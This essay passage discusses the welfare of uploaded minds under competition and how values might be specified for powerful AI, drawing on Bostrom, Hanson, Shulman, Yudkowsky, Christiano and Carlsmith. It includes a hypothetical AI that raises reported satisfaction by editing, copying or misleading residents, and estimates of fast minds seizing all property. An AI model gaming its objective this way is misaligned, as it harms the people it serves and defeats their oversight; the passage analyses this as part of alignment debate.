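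Play might also survive because it advertises ability. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and a mind that writes poetry may be showing that it has ability to spare. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many animal displays serve to attract mates, whom uploads wouldn't need in order to reproduce. An auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders today look at bank statements and ignore expensive watches. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

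The investor Peter McCluskey is less worried. He argues on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that if something we value would vanish in one recognisable step, most people who cared about it would refuse to take that step. Those who took it for a little extra efficiency perhaps never cared very much. This is a fair point about things people can observe, such as friendship, but consciousness may be impossible to observe from outside.

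The other way is harder to resist. Someone might repeatedly give up a millionth of what she values to double the rest. McCluskey offers the small consolation that people could recognise the last step and would have little reason to take it, though by then they would have little left to protect.

Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. He claims that we can't assume evolution will keep producing ever more complex and conscious creatures just because it has so far.

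### Hanson's world of workaholics

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a competitive upload economy in far more detail and finds much to like in it. He assumes that copying is cheap and that there are few ways to alter a mind, then uses standard economics and other established sciences to predict how the uploads, or "ems", would live.

He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people have been scanned for the labour market. Most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people, an elite he compares to Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. The copies work perhaps 12 hours a day. Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of a task or working day, and it ends or retires when the work is done. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they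 learn on the job is usually lost. After a few centuries of experience, an em becomes too inflexible to compete and retires to a much slower speed, which is cheap because the cost of running a mind is roughly proportional to its speed.

"Subsistence wages" could describe very different lives. McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's book, asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1% above it. If round-the-clock work paid 50% more than an em's running costs, the em could support itself by working 16 hours out of 24. At 1%, it would have to work for all but about 14 minutes of the day. An em can afford Hanson's 12-hour workday only if an hour's work pays for at least two hours of running. A drop in wages that would look small on a chart could therefore turn his world into one where ems do nothing but work.

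Most people would still call a 12-hour day at subsistence wages a bad life. Hanson answers that ems need not suffer hunger, pain, illness or dirt, and that they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. He adds that being poor hurts less when nearly everyone else is poor too. Above all, he argues, employers choose to copy people who love their work, and he notes that productive people tend to be happier.

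This argument is stronger than the testimony of a mind that has edited itself to be content, because nobody has altered these workers. They began as humans who enjoyed working long days, and we don't usually think that a surgeon who loves her job is mistaken about how her life is going. Her copies may have excellent lives on a hedonist or desire theory, but on an objective list theory they would probably lack some goods, because Hanson expects children to be rare among ems and leisure to matter less.

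The economist Bryan Caplan disputes this cheerful picture in a 2016 Econlib review. He asks why employers wouldn't motivate ems by threatening them with the pain and hunger that Hanson says they can avoid. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it works badly. Caplan responds that they can't use it because free workers would quit. He thinks fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit.

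Caplan is right that we can learn little about workers who can't leave from evidence about workers who can. Hanson also argues that low wages make slavery unprofitable, since a free em costs hardly more to hire than a slave costs to run. That weakens the main motive for owning ems, but it wouldn't protect an em whose owner was cruel or believed that frightening it would produce 5% more work. The right to leave an employer, or to stop running altogether, may therefore matter more for an em's wellbeing than its wage.

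Caplan also suspects that selection would go further than Hanson allows. If employers can copy anyone, they might choose humble people with hardly any personal life, and most of the book's chapters on love, religion and friendship would describe a world that never came about. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, argued that ems who cared about beautiful surroundings would lose to ems who thought only about their jobs. Another replied that the surroundings could be luxurious as long as they weren't too distracting. Both could be right at different times, since a taste for mountain views might make almost no difference at first and still be a disadvantage after enough rounds of copying.

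### Would the most productive mood be a pleasant one?

Selection for enthusiasm works only with the moods that people already have. If employers could also adjust moods, they could install whichever one made an em most productive. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that workers' feelings would then depend on which ones brought the owners the highest return, so it would be a mistake to infer them from the workers' hours or surroundings.

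Surveys of present-day humans give a little reason for optimism. People worldwide rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and their feelings average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. So moderate cheerfulness has probably been useful to humans, and it might be useful to uploads. But traits that helped hunter-gatherers may not help an upload doing accounting in a data centre. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy and well liked. If so, employers might prefer uploads that are less cheerful. An anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might make uploads more productive.

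Bostrom also describes a much worse possibility, in which a worker labors at full stretch and his next break, 49 years away, will be his death. But joyful eagerness could equally turn out to be the best mood for most jobs, and then the upload economy might be close to paradise. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which is right.

If enjoyment makes workers more productive, competition will spread it. If it makes no difference, competition will neither spread nor remove it, and anyone who builds or edits a mind can add it without making that mind less competitive. But if enjoyment slows growth by 1% a period, minds that enjoy themselves will be outcompeted, like the music lovers in the earlier calculation, unless somebody intervenes.

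McCluskey, at Bayesian Investor, thinks designers could make minds enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He suspects that we dislike work largely because we evolved for shorter time horizons than a modern career requires, and he would gladly change that in himself. He admits that even the tiny burden of storing the instructions for valuing fun could matter over enough cycles of reproduction, but he is fairly hopeful that people would agree to bear it because it is so small.

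A mind can love its work even when the work isn't worth loving. If it felt nothing but delight while checking invoices for 900 years, its position would be much like Peer's when he was making table legs, but worse, because Peer moved on to new passions.

### Copies that act as one organism

Some of the strongest competitors might be groups of copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims would have several advantages over uploads that each want to survive.

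The simplest gain comes from the fact that nobody works equally well all day. A group of uploads could save a member's state when she is rested and concentrating hardest. Whenever a short job came up, it would start a copy from that state, let her work for less than an hour and delete her before she tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best pupils as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. It could trust its members' motives because it would replace each one before her values had time to drift.

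At subsistence wages, a modest advantage of this kind would let superorganisms outbid ordinary uploads for hardware. It could matter even more in war. Shulman imagines an attack that would destroy the enemy completely but provoke a response that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who wanted to live would be horrified, but a superorganism could regard the losses as routine and fill the captured hardware with new copies.

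In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that property, contracts and trade would provide most of these gains at much lower cost. An em could agree before copying itself that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. That requires people who accept such bargains peacefully, but far more people would do so than would devote themselves to a collective. A group that kept resetting its members would also lose what they had learned, and it might be unable to merge one copy's skill at law with another's at plumbing. Hanson adds that firms and families have always shared values more easily than nations have.

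This is a good argument against expecting one superorganism to take over the world, but it doesn't rule out many superorganisms the size of a firm. Life inside one might be pleasant from moment to moment, since every member would be fresh and absorbed in her work. But she would never have an evening after work or see how anything turned out. Whether a million such hours make up one good life or a million very short ones depends on how we count copies.

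### Taxes, subsidies and a single power

Stopping minds of the dangerous kind from appearing would be difficult, and it is already too late to stop all of them. Bostrom thinks uploads could prevent random copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it, but would find it much harder to predict what would emerge when minds combined modules, acquired new abilities or simply grew up. A footnote mentions pacts that let a trusted party reverse an edit. Ruling out every surprise might require a society that banned all experiments, which he considers bad in itself. Even such a ban would not be enough, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to have more descendants.

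So he prefers to change what succeeds. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole. This would be better than a ban, because people could still outsource the tasks where doing so helped most. The policy would not have to drive out every unconscious competitor, since many would be harmless or useful.

Bostrom doubts, for three reasons, that uploads could manage this privately by spending their own money on the lives they value. More productive minds might steal from them or bend the law in their own favour. Some of their descendants might develop different values, and too few other minds might adopt theirs to make up for the loss. And if millions of people each wanted music lovers to exist in the distant future, each could leave the others to pay for it.

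In the earlier example, a government could keep the two groups' wealth level with a fairly light tax, taking about 0.5% of the full-time workers' wealth each period and giving it to the music lovers. But this would expose the music lovers to competition from abroad, because their country's total wealth would grow 0.5% less per period than that of a rival country containing only full-time workers. If the two countries began equal, the one with the tax would own about 0.7% of their combined wealth after 1,000 periods.

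This is why Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces. It could support less productive lives because it would have no rivals. If no singleton forms by agreement, one might emerge from war. Minds that could prove their permanent loyalty, perhaps including some music lovers, might bargain their way into the winning coalition, but Bostrom regards this route as damaging and dangerous.

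The single power proposed as a remedy might be a tyranny with no outside enemies and no end. Shulman shows how such a government could strengthen itself by staffing its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal mind, assigning a watcher to every resident and replacing watchers before they began to have doubts. Past tyrannies have often fallen because soldiers changed sides or the ruler died, but neither would have to happen here. Shulman notes that the same arrangement could enforce a liberal constitution. The outcome would therefore depend on whose mind was copied and what it was loyal to, and nobody could easily correct a mistake.

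He also describes a less centralised version, in which rival powers could send out joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The inspectors would look for treaty breaches, communicate only in short public messages and regularly return to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. This seems a safer start than one loyal police force, because each side could raise the alarm about the others. However, Sotala expects all such efforts to fail.

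McCluskey, at Bayesian Investor, suggests that enforcement could often wait until the minds causing concern made up about 1% of the population. How much warning this gives depends on how fast they outgrow everyone else. A group that starts as one in a million and grows 1% per period relative to the rest takes about 930 periods to reach 1%. If it doubles relative to the rest each period, it takes just over 13. Waiting is therefore reasonable for small edits to existing uploads, but reckless for a new kind of mind that can do everyone's job at half the price. Even when waiting is reasonable, the authorities would need to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough not to be fooled.

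### The assumptions that decide

Hanson and Bostrom disagree less than their tone suggests, because they describe different periods. Hanson's era lasts a year or two by the calendar, though it feels like millennia to fast ems. Its minds are still recognisably human because nobody knows how to redesign them. Bostrom is concerned with what happens once somebody does know. Hanson's age of happy workaholics could come first without preventing the empty one Bostrom describes. Their answers about wellbeing depend mainly on four questions.

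| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers take minds apart and redesign them? | Outsourcing could remove consciousness | Uploads stay close to the people they came from |
| Do the things we value slow a mind's growth? | Competition removes them unless someone pays to keep them | Competition spares or even spreads them |
| Can uploads refuse a job or stop running? | Employers need willing workers | Employers can use fear |
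| Can anyone limit copying everywhere? | Wages can stay well above subsistence | Wages fall until copying stops paying |

Experiments on early uploads could help with the first two questions. The third and fourth are political, and people could start to settle them before anyone uploads. The second is probably the most important, because a small but lasting disadvantage is enough to eliminate something valuable, and a small advantage is enough to preserve it.

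### If AI systems do the work first

All this assumes that employers will want uploads. Hanson guessed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. That now looks very unlikely, because AI systems already do a great deal of skilled office work, and even Schons's optimistic forecast puts human emulation in the late 2040s. An employer who hires an upload has to run a whole human brain, including parts the job doesn't need, such as those that control balance. A system built for the task would almost certainly cost less.

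Uploads would then have little to gain by competing for wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) explores how AI could push human workers' pay below what they need to live on. Uploads would be exposed to the same pressure, though they might need less. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people would still become much better off because they would also have income from investments. Their company has a commercial interest in automation. Investment income would also help only those who own assets or receive a share from those who do.

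For uploads with investments, this could be a much better world than Hanson's. Nobody would select them for their willingness to work, and nobody would profit from making them anxious. Copying would also do less harm to bystanders. If an upload's investments pay 100 times her running costs and she makes 99 copies, all 100 of them will live at subsistence. A neighbour who makes none stays rich, because the copies aren't competing for his job. Average income could collapse while all the uploads who were cautious about copying lived very well, as long as the law didn't make them support other people's copies.

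However, the unconscious economy becomes more likely. Bostrom thinks the danger of a workforce that feels nothing is greatest with AI, because its design may be so unlike a human mind. Such a workforce could be very good for conscious minds if it did the drudgery and they received the proceeds. Bostrom suggests that robots without feelings could leave eudaemonic agents with more resources, even if the robots owned property. But it would be a disaster if the machines kept the proceeds and spent them on more machines.

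The uploads would therefore depend on their property rights lasting. In his review at Econlib, Caplan calculates the risk for people who live alongside much faster minds. If each generation of fast minds has a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, and 100 generations pass in a calendar year, the chance of losing everything within the year is about 40%. The 0.5% figure is invented, but the problem remains at much lower figures. At 0.01% per generation, an upload living at human speed would face a risk of about 1% a year and have about a one in 22,000 chance of still owning anything after 1,000 years.

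## Can the values be written down, or only a way of finding them?

Secure property would protect an upload's power to get what it wants, but not a value that an edit had deleted or that nobody had thought to mention. A value specification is meant to protect those values. A direct specification lists what matters, and an indirect one gives a method for finding out, such as asking what one would still want after ten more years of thought. Anyone giving a powerful AI system a goal must also choose between the two, and most writing on the subject is about AI.

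### One missing item

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex, so a full list would be very long, and fragile, so leaving out a single item could make the future almost worthless. Complexity doesn't imply fragility. If you forget the butter on a long shopping list, you still have the rest of your groceries, but if you leave the yeast out of a bread recipe, you ruin the whole loaf.

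Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all our values but no wish to avoid repetition might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might love the feelings of discovery and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends, and so become its own experience machine. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

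An intelligent mind that never tried anything new would miss better options, but Yudkowsky argues that avoiding this takes only enough curiosity to find a good option, not boredom. Suppose a mind that never tires has a million hours to fill with music, and each song lasts an hour, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 10. To get the most total enjoyment, it should try about 1,400 songs and then play the best one for the remaining hours. With 100 times as many hours, it should try only ten times as many songs. The longer such a mind lives, the smaller the share of its time it should spend exploring, whereas most people want some novelty every week however good their favourite song is.

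Boredom is also hard to write down. In *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay from the same month, Yudkowsky points out that we wouldn't want to get bored with breathing, but we do want to tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if a few pixels change colour. Anyone who wrote "avoid repetition" into an upload would first have to define what counts as repetition.

The claim that value is fragile is most convincing for a mind that can pursue one goal to its limit with nobody to stop it. Plenty of people eat the same breakfast and walk the same route for forty years without ruining their lives, because they have other desires, and friends who interrupt them. An upload that deleted its capacity for boredom would be in more danger, since it could arrange its whole world around one pleasure. But in a society of many minds with different gaps in their values, no single gap would necessarily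 make the future worthless.

### A genie that takes people literally

Moral theories can go badly wrong when people follow them without common sense. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) imagines an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, then enforce them exactly as worded, throughout the universe and forever. The table shows what might follow from some familiar instructions.

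| Instruction | What the genie might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one moment |
| Minimise human suffering | Painlessly kill everyone |
| Satisfy human desires as fully as possible | Rewire people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground |
| Never harm a human | Break the rule, if every option, including doing nothing, harms someone |

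Rewiring people's desires is easier than building a utopia that satisfies them, for two reasons. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy them all. Different people's desires also conflict, as when several runners want to win the same race. People rewired to want only to lie on the ground would have neither problem.

Today's AI systems are much better than this genie at working out what people mean, so literal misreading is less of a worry than it was in 2012. But a system can understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

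Suppose a community of 100 uploads tells such a system to maximise the average satisfaction that residents report, on a scale from 0 to 10. Initially, 99 report 5 and one reports 10. The system could spend its budget on better virtual homes and raise the average from 5.05 to 7. Or it could edit the 99 so that they report 10 whatever happens, which would cost less and raise the average to 10.

If the community forbids editing, the system can make 9,900 copies of the contented resident, which raises the average to 9.95 without making any of the others happier. If the community forbids copying too, the system can show residents news that lowers their expectations. Each ban rules out one method, but the system still scores better by changing the people who do the reporting. Muehlhauser and Helm quote Chalmers's warning about this kind of outcome, in which an AI fulfils our values by changing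 them.

### What a short list can do

The genie and the satisfaction program both have something to maximise, but a short list of protections doesn't. It might require that nobody edits a mind without its consent, that every upload is free to leave its employer, and that nobody runs a mind in agony. Such a list doesn't need to define a good life, just as a law against burglary can protect both the stamp collector and the drummer without deciding whose hobby is better.

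In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues against giving an AI a few great moral principles. He supposes that human psychology has 245 components and a programmer transfers rough versions of ten. The AI would then ignore the other 235, for example by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty.

This objection is strong against using a short list as an AI's only goal, but much weaker against a list that limits what anyone may do to people, because those people would still pursue all 245 things themselves. The protections would still have gaps. Requiring consent, for example, would do little to protect an upload if a faster mind could talk it into anything. Yudkowsky also guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. So the list should probably consist mostly of prohibitions, and people should be able to amend it.

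### How narrow is the target?

A society could respect every protection on the list and still miss most of the good it might have done. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people who live in peace and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "easygoing liberalism" to mean the view that this would be about as good as we need.

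They think this view is probably wrong, because such a society could make an enormous mistake without any of its citizens minding. It might treat digital minds as property, or fill the world with blissful minds when friendship and knowledge were what mattered. It might also engineer its members to be content with something mediocre.

One way to compare futures is to give extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between extinction and that best future, and it counts as "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5.

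One toy model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors might include happiness, freedom and diversity. With five of them, the product averages about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand scores above 0.48. If 0.48 is the best we can realistically achieve, about 1.5% of futures score more than half that.

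This result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If value is their average instead, about 69% of futures are more than half as good as the one-in-a-thousand best. Multiplying makes sense for some pairs of factors, since freedom is worth little to someone in constant agony. But it works badly for others, because a happy, free society with little variety has lost some value, though surely not nearly all of it.

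MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that most plausible ways of valuing the future are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great by their standards. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a paradise filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Views that put a ceiling on value can be fussy too. On one that scores good and bad things separately, a future fails to be mostly great if people use even one unit of resources in 10²² for something bad. Only a small group of views would count a wide range of futures as mostly great, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find those views implausible.

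They acknowledge that their own scale gives a reason for doubt. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, we should give it up for a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Few people would accept that gamble. Someone who trusts this reluctance more than the theories can conclude that her values are easygoing.

A similar attitude appears in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 proposal to build AI systems as emulations of people. A critic feared wasting the resources of whole galaxies, but the proposal's author was less concerned about losing 10–20% of that potential, partly because most of what the author wants has diminishing returns. Many outcomes would also satisfy an upload that mainly wants good lives for the people it knows.

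A narrow target would also matter less if people aimed well. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) goes on to ask whether most people will aim at the good. Indirect specification is a way to aim at the good before anyone knows exactly what it is.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

An indirect specification usually relies on extrapolated values, meaning what a person or group would want after learning more and thinking longer under stated conditions. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done as he asked without helping him.

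Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity as a whole would wish for if it were better informed and wiser. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. If his real motive is hatred, and he wishes he were free of hatred, an extrapolated Fred would be horrified, so the AI doesn't count the killing as something he wants.
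3. It lets the modelled people influence one another as they develop, because nobody's values grow in a padded cell.
4. It judges how far to trust each prediction. A prediction counts for less if it could easily have gone another way, if it contradicts itself, or if the person would find it hard to understand today.
5. It looks for wishes that agree, weighing their strength as well as their number. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might cancel a faint and confused one held by 60%.
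6. Where the predictions diverge because humanity hasn't yet made up its mind, the AI leaves the options open. If the whole picture is too chaotic, it stops and doesn't guess.

The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it.

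He meant this procedure only as a starting point. Its most important task would be to work out which procedure people would want instead, and it could then replace itself. For that reason he soon doubted his own rules for weighing agreement, because if changing the rules required a compromise, people might never be able to remove that requirement.

Before the AI acted, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off, but they couldn't keep adjusting it until they liked the result, since that would impose their own values. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the plan would need a judge, because a judge could veto a good future for being strange. For example, many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

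Yudkowsky admitted that the result could also be terrible. If 80% of people were still selfish after all this reflection, they might let anyone with a computer create new minds and torture them, because the rule wouldn't harm anyone who had a say in it. He refused to build in a bill of rights to prevent this because he thought whoever wrote it would be imposing their views on humanity. That is a bad choice for uploads, who would be so much like the potential victims. A ban on torturing minds is at least as likely to be right as anything the extrapolation could produce, and future people could repeal it if they ever found a good reason.

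Another problem is that a model detailed enough to predict someone might itself be a person, created only to help with a forecast. Yudkowsky considered requiring that the models not be conscious, but worried this might bias the answers or keep the process from starting.

### Emulated people as the definition

In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested letting an emulated person define an AI's goal. Researchers would record a volunteer's brain in enough detail that they could use the recordings, together with a preference for simple explanations, to pick out a mathematical model of the volunteer. They would then describe an imaginary situation in which this person has practically unlimited time and computing power and has to write down a utility function. The AI's goal would be defined as whatever the person would write.

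The AI would estimate the answer without anyone having to run the emulation, much as a mathematician can be sure that a huge sum is even without adding it up. At first it might be able to conclude only that the volunteer would almost certainly not choose human extinction, but that would already rule out a lot.

Christiano's version doesn't need a definition of wisdom, because the volunteer decides how to think better and whom to consult. But it gives enormous influence to one person in a very strange situation. After a million years of thought, the volunteer might go mad, or might run a program whose output persuaded them to do something terrible. The simplest model that fits the recordings might also not be a model of the volunteer.

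*Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues more broadly that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and that it is very hard to build a smarter agent that shares someone's goals unless it contains an emulation of that person. One argument is that many of our values refer to ourselves. The author wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and wouldn't be satisfied if someone else solved them. A list of goals would probably miss this, whereas a copy would inherit it. That can cause conflict. If a mother wants to be the one who brings up her daughter, her upload will want that too, and the two may become rivals.

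Because scanners can't yet produce an upload, the post suggests training a program to imitate a particular person. The program would predict the person's actions, at first with the help of recent recordings from their brain. Without these recordings, the task might be so hard that training would produce a mind that was cleverer than the person and only pretending to be them. The trainers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the program had to learn how the person makes decisions instead of reading decisions they had already made.

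Readers of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* raised several objections:

- **Abuse.** People could run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them without anyone finding out. The author agreed that society would need a plan but thought one would emerge as uploading became practical.
- **Bad originals.** A faithful copy of a charming and completely amoral executive would be just as amoral and might be far more powerful. The author would upload many people, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms, as they do now.
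- **Competition.** A rival could abandon human design and build minds that hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. The author hoped for regulation, or for a way of improving emulations that would let them keep up.
- **Drift.** A fast copy might soon have different values. The author replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change, but that is as weak a test here as it is for an edited mind. The author concedes that a copy would tend to grow away from its original unless it kept studying them.

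Another critic questioned whether an upload was necessary, because there might be facts about the right way to turn muddled feelings and intuitions into definite values. If so, an AI could apply those facts directly, while an emulation might lack the ability or interest to discover them. The author doubts that such facts exist, and thinks human values are so complex that working them out exactly would require running the person's mind anyway.

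The best argument for a faithful copy is that it would preserve the 235 components that nobody managed to write down. But the copy would also inherit the original's confusions, and it would still have to decide how to develop.

### Why should the improved self decide?

All these procedures hand the question to someone supposedly better placed to answer it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what gives that person authority. He imagines a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors for reasons he can't grasp, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He would agree if he became that being, but he would also agree with almost anything after effective brainwashing.

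Carlsmith's more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Someone extrapolating an altruist's values has to decide whether the extrapolation includes her reading it. He considers three ways to settle such questions and finds problems with each.

Even complete information can't settle how someone should weigh loyalty against fairness unless there are facts about value to discover, and on the view Carlsmith is examining, there are none.

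Her present attitudes might settle them. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" reflects this approach. But she may be torn about who she wishes she were, and the approach treats her current ideas about self-improvement as beyond criticism.

A person's improved attitudes might settle her values, but someone has to choose the improvements first, and her later approval can't show that the choice was right.

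Yudkowsky partly answers this circularity. We can't start by asking what we would call wise if we were wiser, so we start with something plainer, such as knowing more facts. We then ask that better-informed self what wisdom is and use the answer in the next round. This works well while the early steps are uncontroversial, as when Fred learns where the diamond is, but different sensible starting points may not lead to the same place.

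Christiano's volunteer raises another form of the problem, because someone has to decide whether the volunteer starts alone or with friends, and how long they have. Carlsmith finds he can always imagine a more careful process, with a hundred copies checking each step instead of ten, or a billion years of thought instead of a thousand. Uploading someone faithfully avoids these choices only because it leaves them to the copy.

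Carlsmith suggests treating idealised selves as advisers. If nearly all of them would reject a plan, such as devoting one's life to eating bricks, that is a good reason to reject it. If they disagree, there may be no right answer to find, and the person has to choose, partly creating her values in the process. Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this, because he wanted the AI to leave options open where wishes diverge and denied that its conclusions had any moral authority. But the possibility of such disagreement makes extrapolation less likely to settle most of the hard questions.

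### Choosing which edits count as improvements

Extrapolating someone's values means predicting what she would want after a series of self-modifications, which the designer of the procedure has to choose. In the ideal version Yudkowsky describes, the AI tries to work out what would happen if it upgraded her mind by adding knowledge, letting her think for a year, or letting her grow up for fifty years and seeing what she then believed.

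Removing Fred's hatred seems a fair choice, since he wants to be rid of it. It is much less clear whether removing a mother's partiality towards her own children would make her fairer or just make her someone else. Under a procedure that includes this edit, she might want her savings to go to needy strangers, and under one that leaves it out, to her children. Either answer could truthfully be called what she would want on reflection.

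The order of the upgrades can matter even when everyone agrees on what they should be. Suppose an upload is deciding whether to keep her deep attachment to her brother. Before she decides, she wants to learn what it is like to care for him through a year of illness, and to read the best case for a life without family ties.

Suppose her attachment starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she will keep it if it ends above 50. The book lowers her attachment by 20 whenever she reads it. The year of care raises her attachment by 30 if it is at least 40 when the year begins, because she is glad to be needed. If it is below 40, she resents the work and her attachment falls by 10.

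| Order | At the start | After the first experience | After both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, then book | 50 | 80 | 60 | Keeps the attachment |
| Book, then care | 50 | 30 | 20 | Deletes it |

Either way, she has read the same book and nursed the same brother. If she keeps her attachment, she could argue that reading the book first would have spoiled the year, and if she deletes it, that nursing him first would have stopped her from reading the book with an open mind. She has made no factual mistake in either case, and neither order is obviously right.

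An upload could test for this problem by putting 20 copies of herself through the experiences in different orders, if she thought that fair to them. If 19 of them kept the attachment, she would have a good reason to keep it too. If they split evenly, running a thousand more would only measure the split more precisely. She could still put off the edit, because she could delete the attachment later but might never want it back once it was gone. Otherwise she would have to decide whether she would rather become the woman who keeps the attachment or the one who gives it up.

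## Which choices must be made beforehand, and what could enforce them?

A person must decide whether to leave her brain before a destructive scan, because she can't return to it afterward. Some other choices can wait. An upload who can't decide whether to keep her attachment to her brother can put off the question for a century and lose very little.

A choice has to come before a step if at least one of these is true:

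- **The step is irreversible.** Deleting the only copy of a mind is an example.
- **The default is bad.** If nobody sets a limit on suffering, an emulation that wakes in agony stays in agony until someone happens to notice.
- **The changed mind could no longer object.** An upload who has edited herself to love obedience won't complain about being obedient.

The last condition is the least familiar. Societies find many of their mistakes because the victims complain, but editing the victims' minds can stop the complaints without correcting the mistakes.

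People can often start with a temporary rule for these questions instead of finding the right answer in advance, as long as the rule keeps the question open until they know more.

| Choice | Default if nobody decides | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as survival | Patients trust whatever method the clinic sells | Not for someone about to have a destructive scan |
| How many copies, and with what claims | Whoever holds the file makes as many as will pay | No, but a temporary limit will do |
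| When someone may pause or delete a copy | Whoever pays for the hardware decides | Deletion can't; pausing can |
| Which traits minds may edit | Sellers and employers decide | Mostly, except for edits that prevent later ones |
| A limit on suffering | There is no limit | No |
| Whether the earlier or later self decides | The later self, who is the only one still there | Only until each edit |
| Who controls the hardware | The owner of the computers | No |
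| What competition may reward | Whatever multiplies fastest | Partly |

Philosophers may never agree on whether a person survives uploading, but healthy patients can put off the scan, and courts can divide property without deciding whether an upload is the same person as the original. Limits on copying are more urgent because they are much easier to loosen than to tighten. A parliament could quickly raise the limit from ten copies per person to 1,000. Lowering it again would mean ending as many as 990 lives for each person copied, or taking away rights those people already had, and they might be able to vote. The first limit should therefore be lower than seems necessary.

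A paused mind can be restarted, but it can't ask anyone to do so, and a pause that never ends is much like deletion. A reasonable temporary rule would allow pausing but not deletion, and would require a restart date and a named person responsible for the restart.

Developers have to set a limit on suffering before they run the first emulation. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind left in pain over a 48-hour weekend would suffer for about five and a half years. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that an early emulation might spend long periods in states unlike those of any normal human brain, so observers who rely on human signs of pain could miss its suffering. They also note that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. One crude precaution would be to run the first emulations no faster than an outside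 observer can follow.

Control of the hardware matters most, because whoever has it can break all the other rules. An operator can read, copy, pause or edit an upload without her knowledge. At a minimum, no single organisation should be able to edit her.

Rules about competition can wait longer, because anything with only a small disadvantage takes many generations of copying to disappear. But someone must already have the power to make such rules when they become necessary.

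### How safeguards fail

Bostrom expects that uploads who kept backups in several places would run very little risk of accidental death, but backups protect less well against a bad edit. Suppose an upload saves a backup in January, edits her values in February, and by December is content, though her family is appalled. Starting the backup would create someone with the old values, but the edited upload would still exist with the new ones. Deleting her would be close to killing her. Reversing only the edit would avoid that, but by then it would have shaped ten months of habits and friendships.

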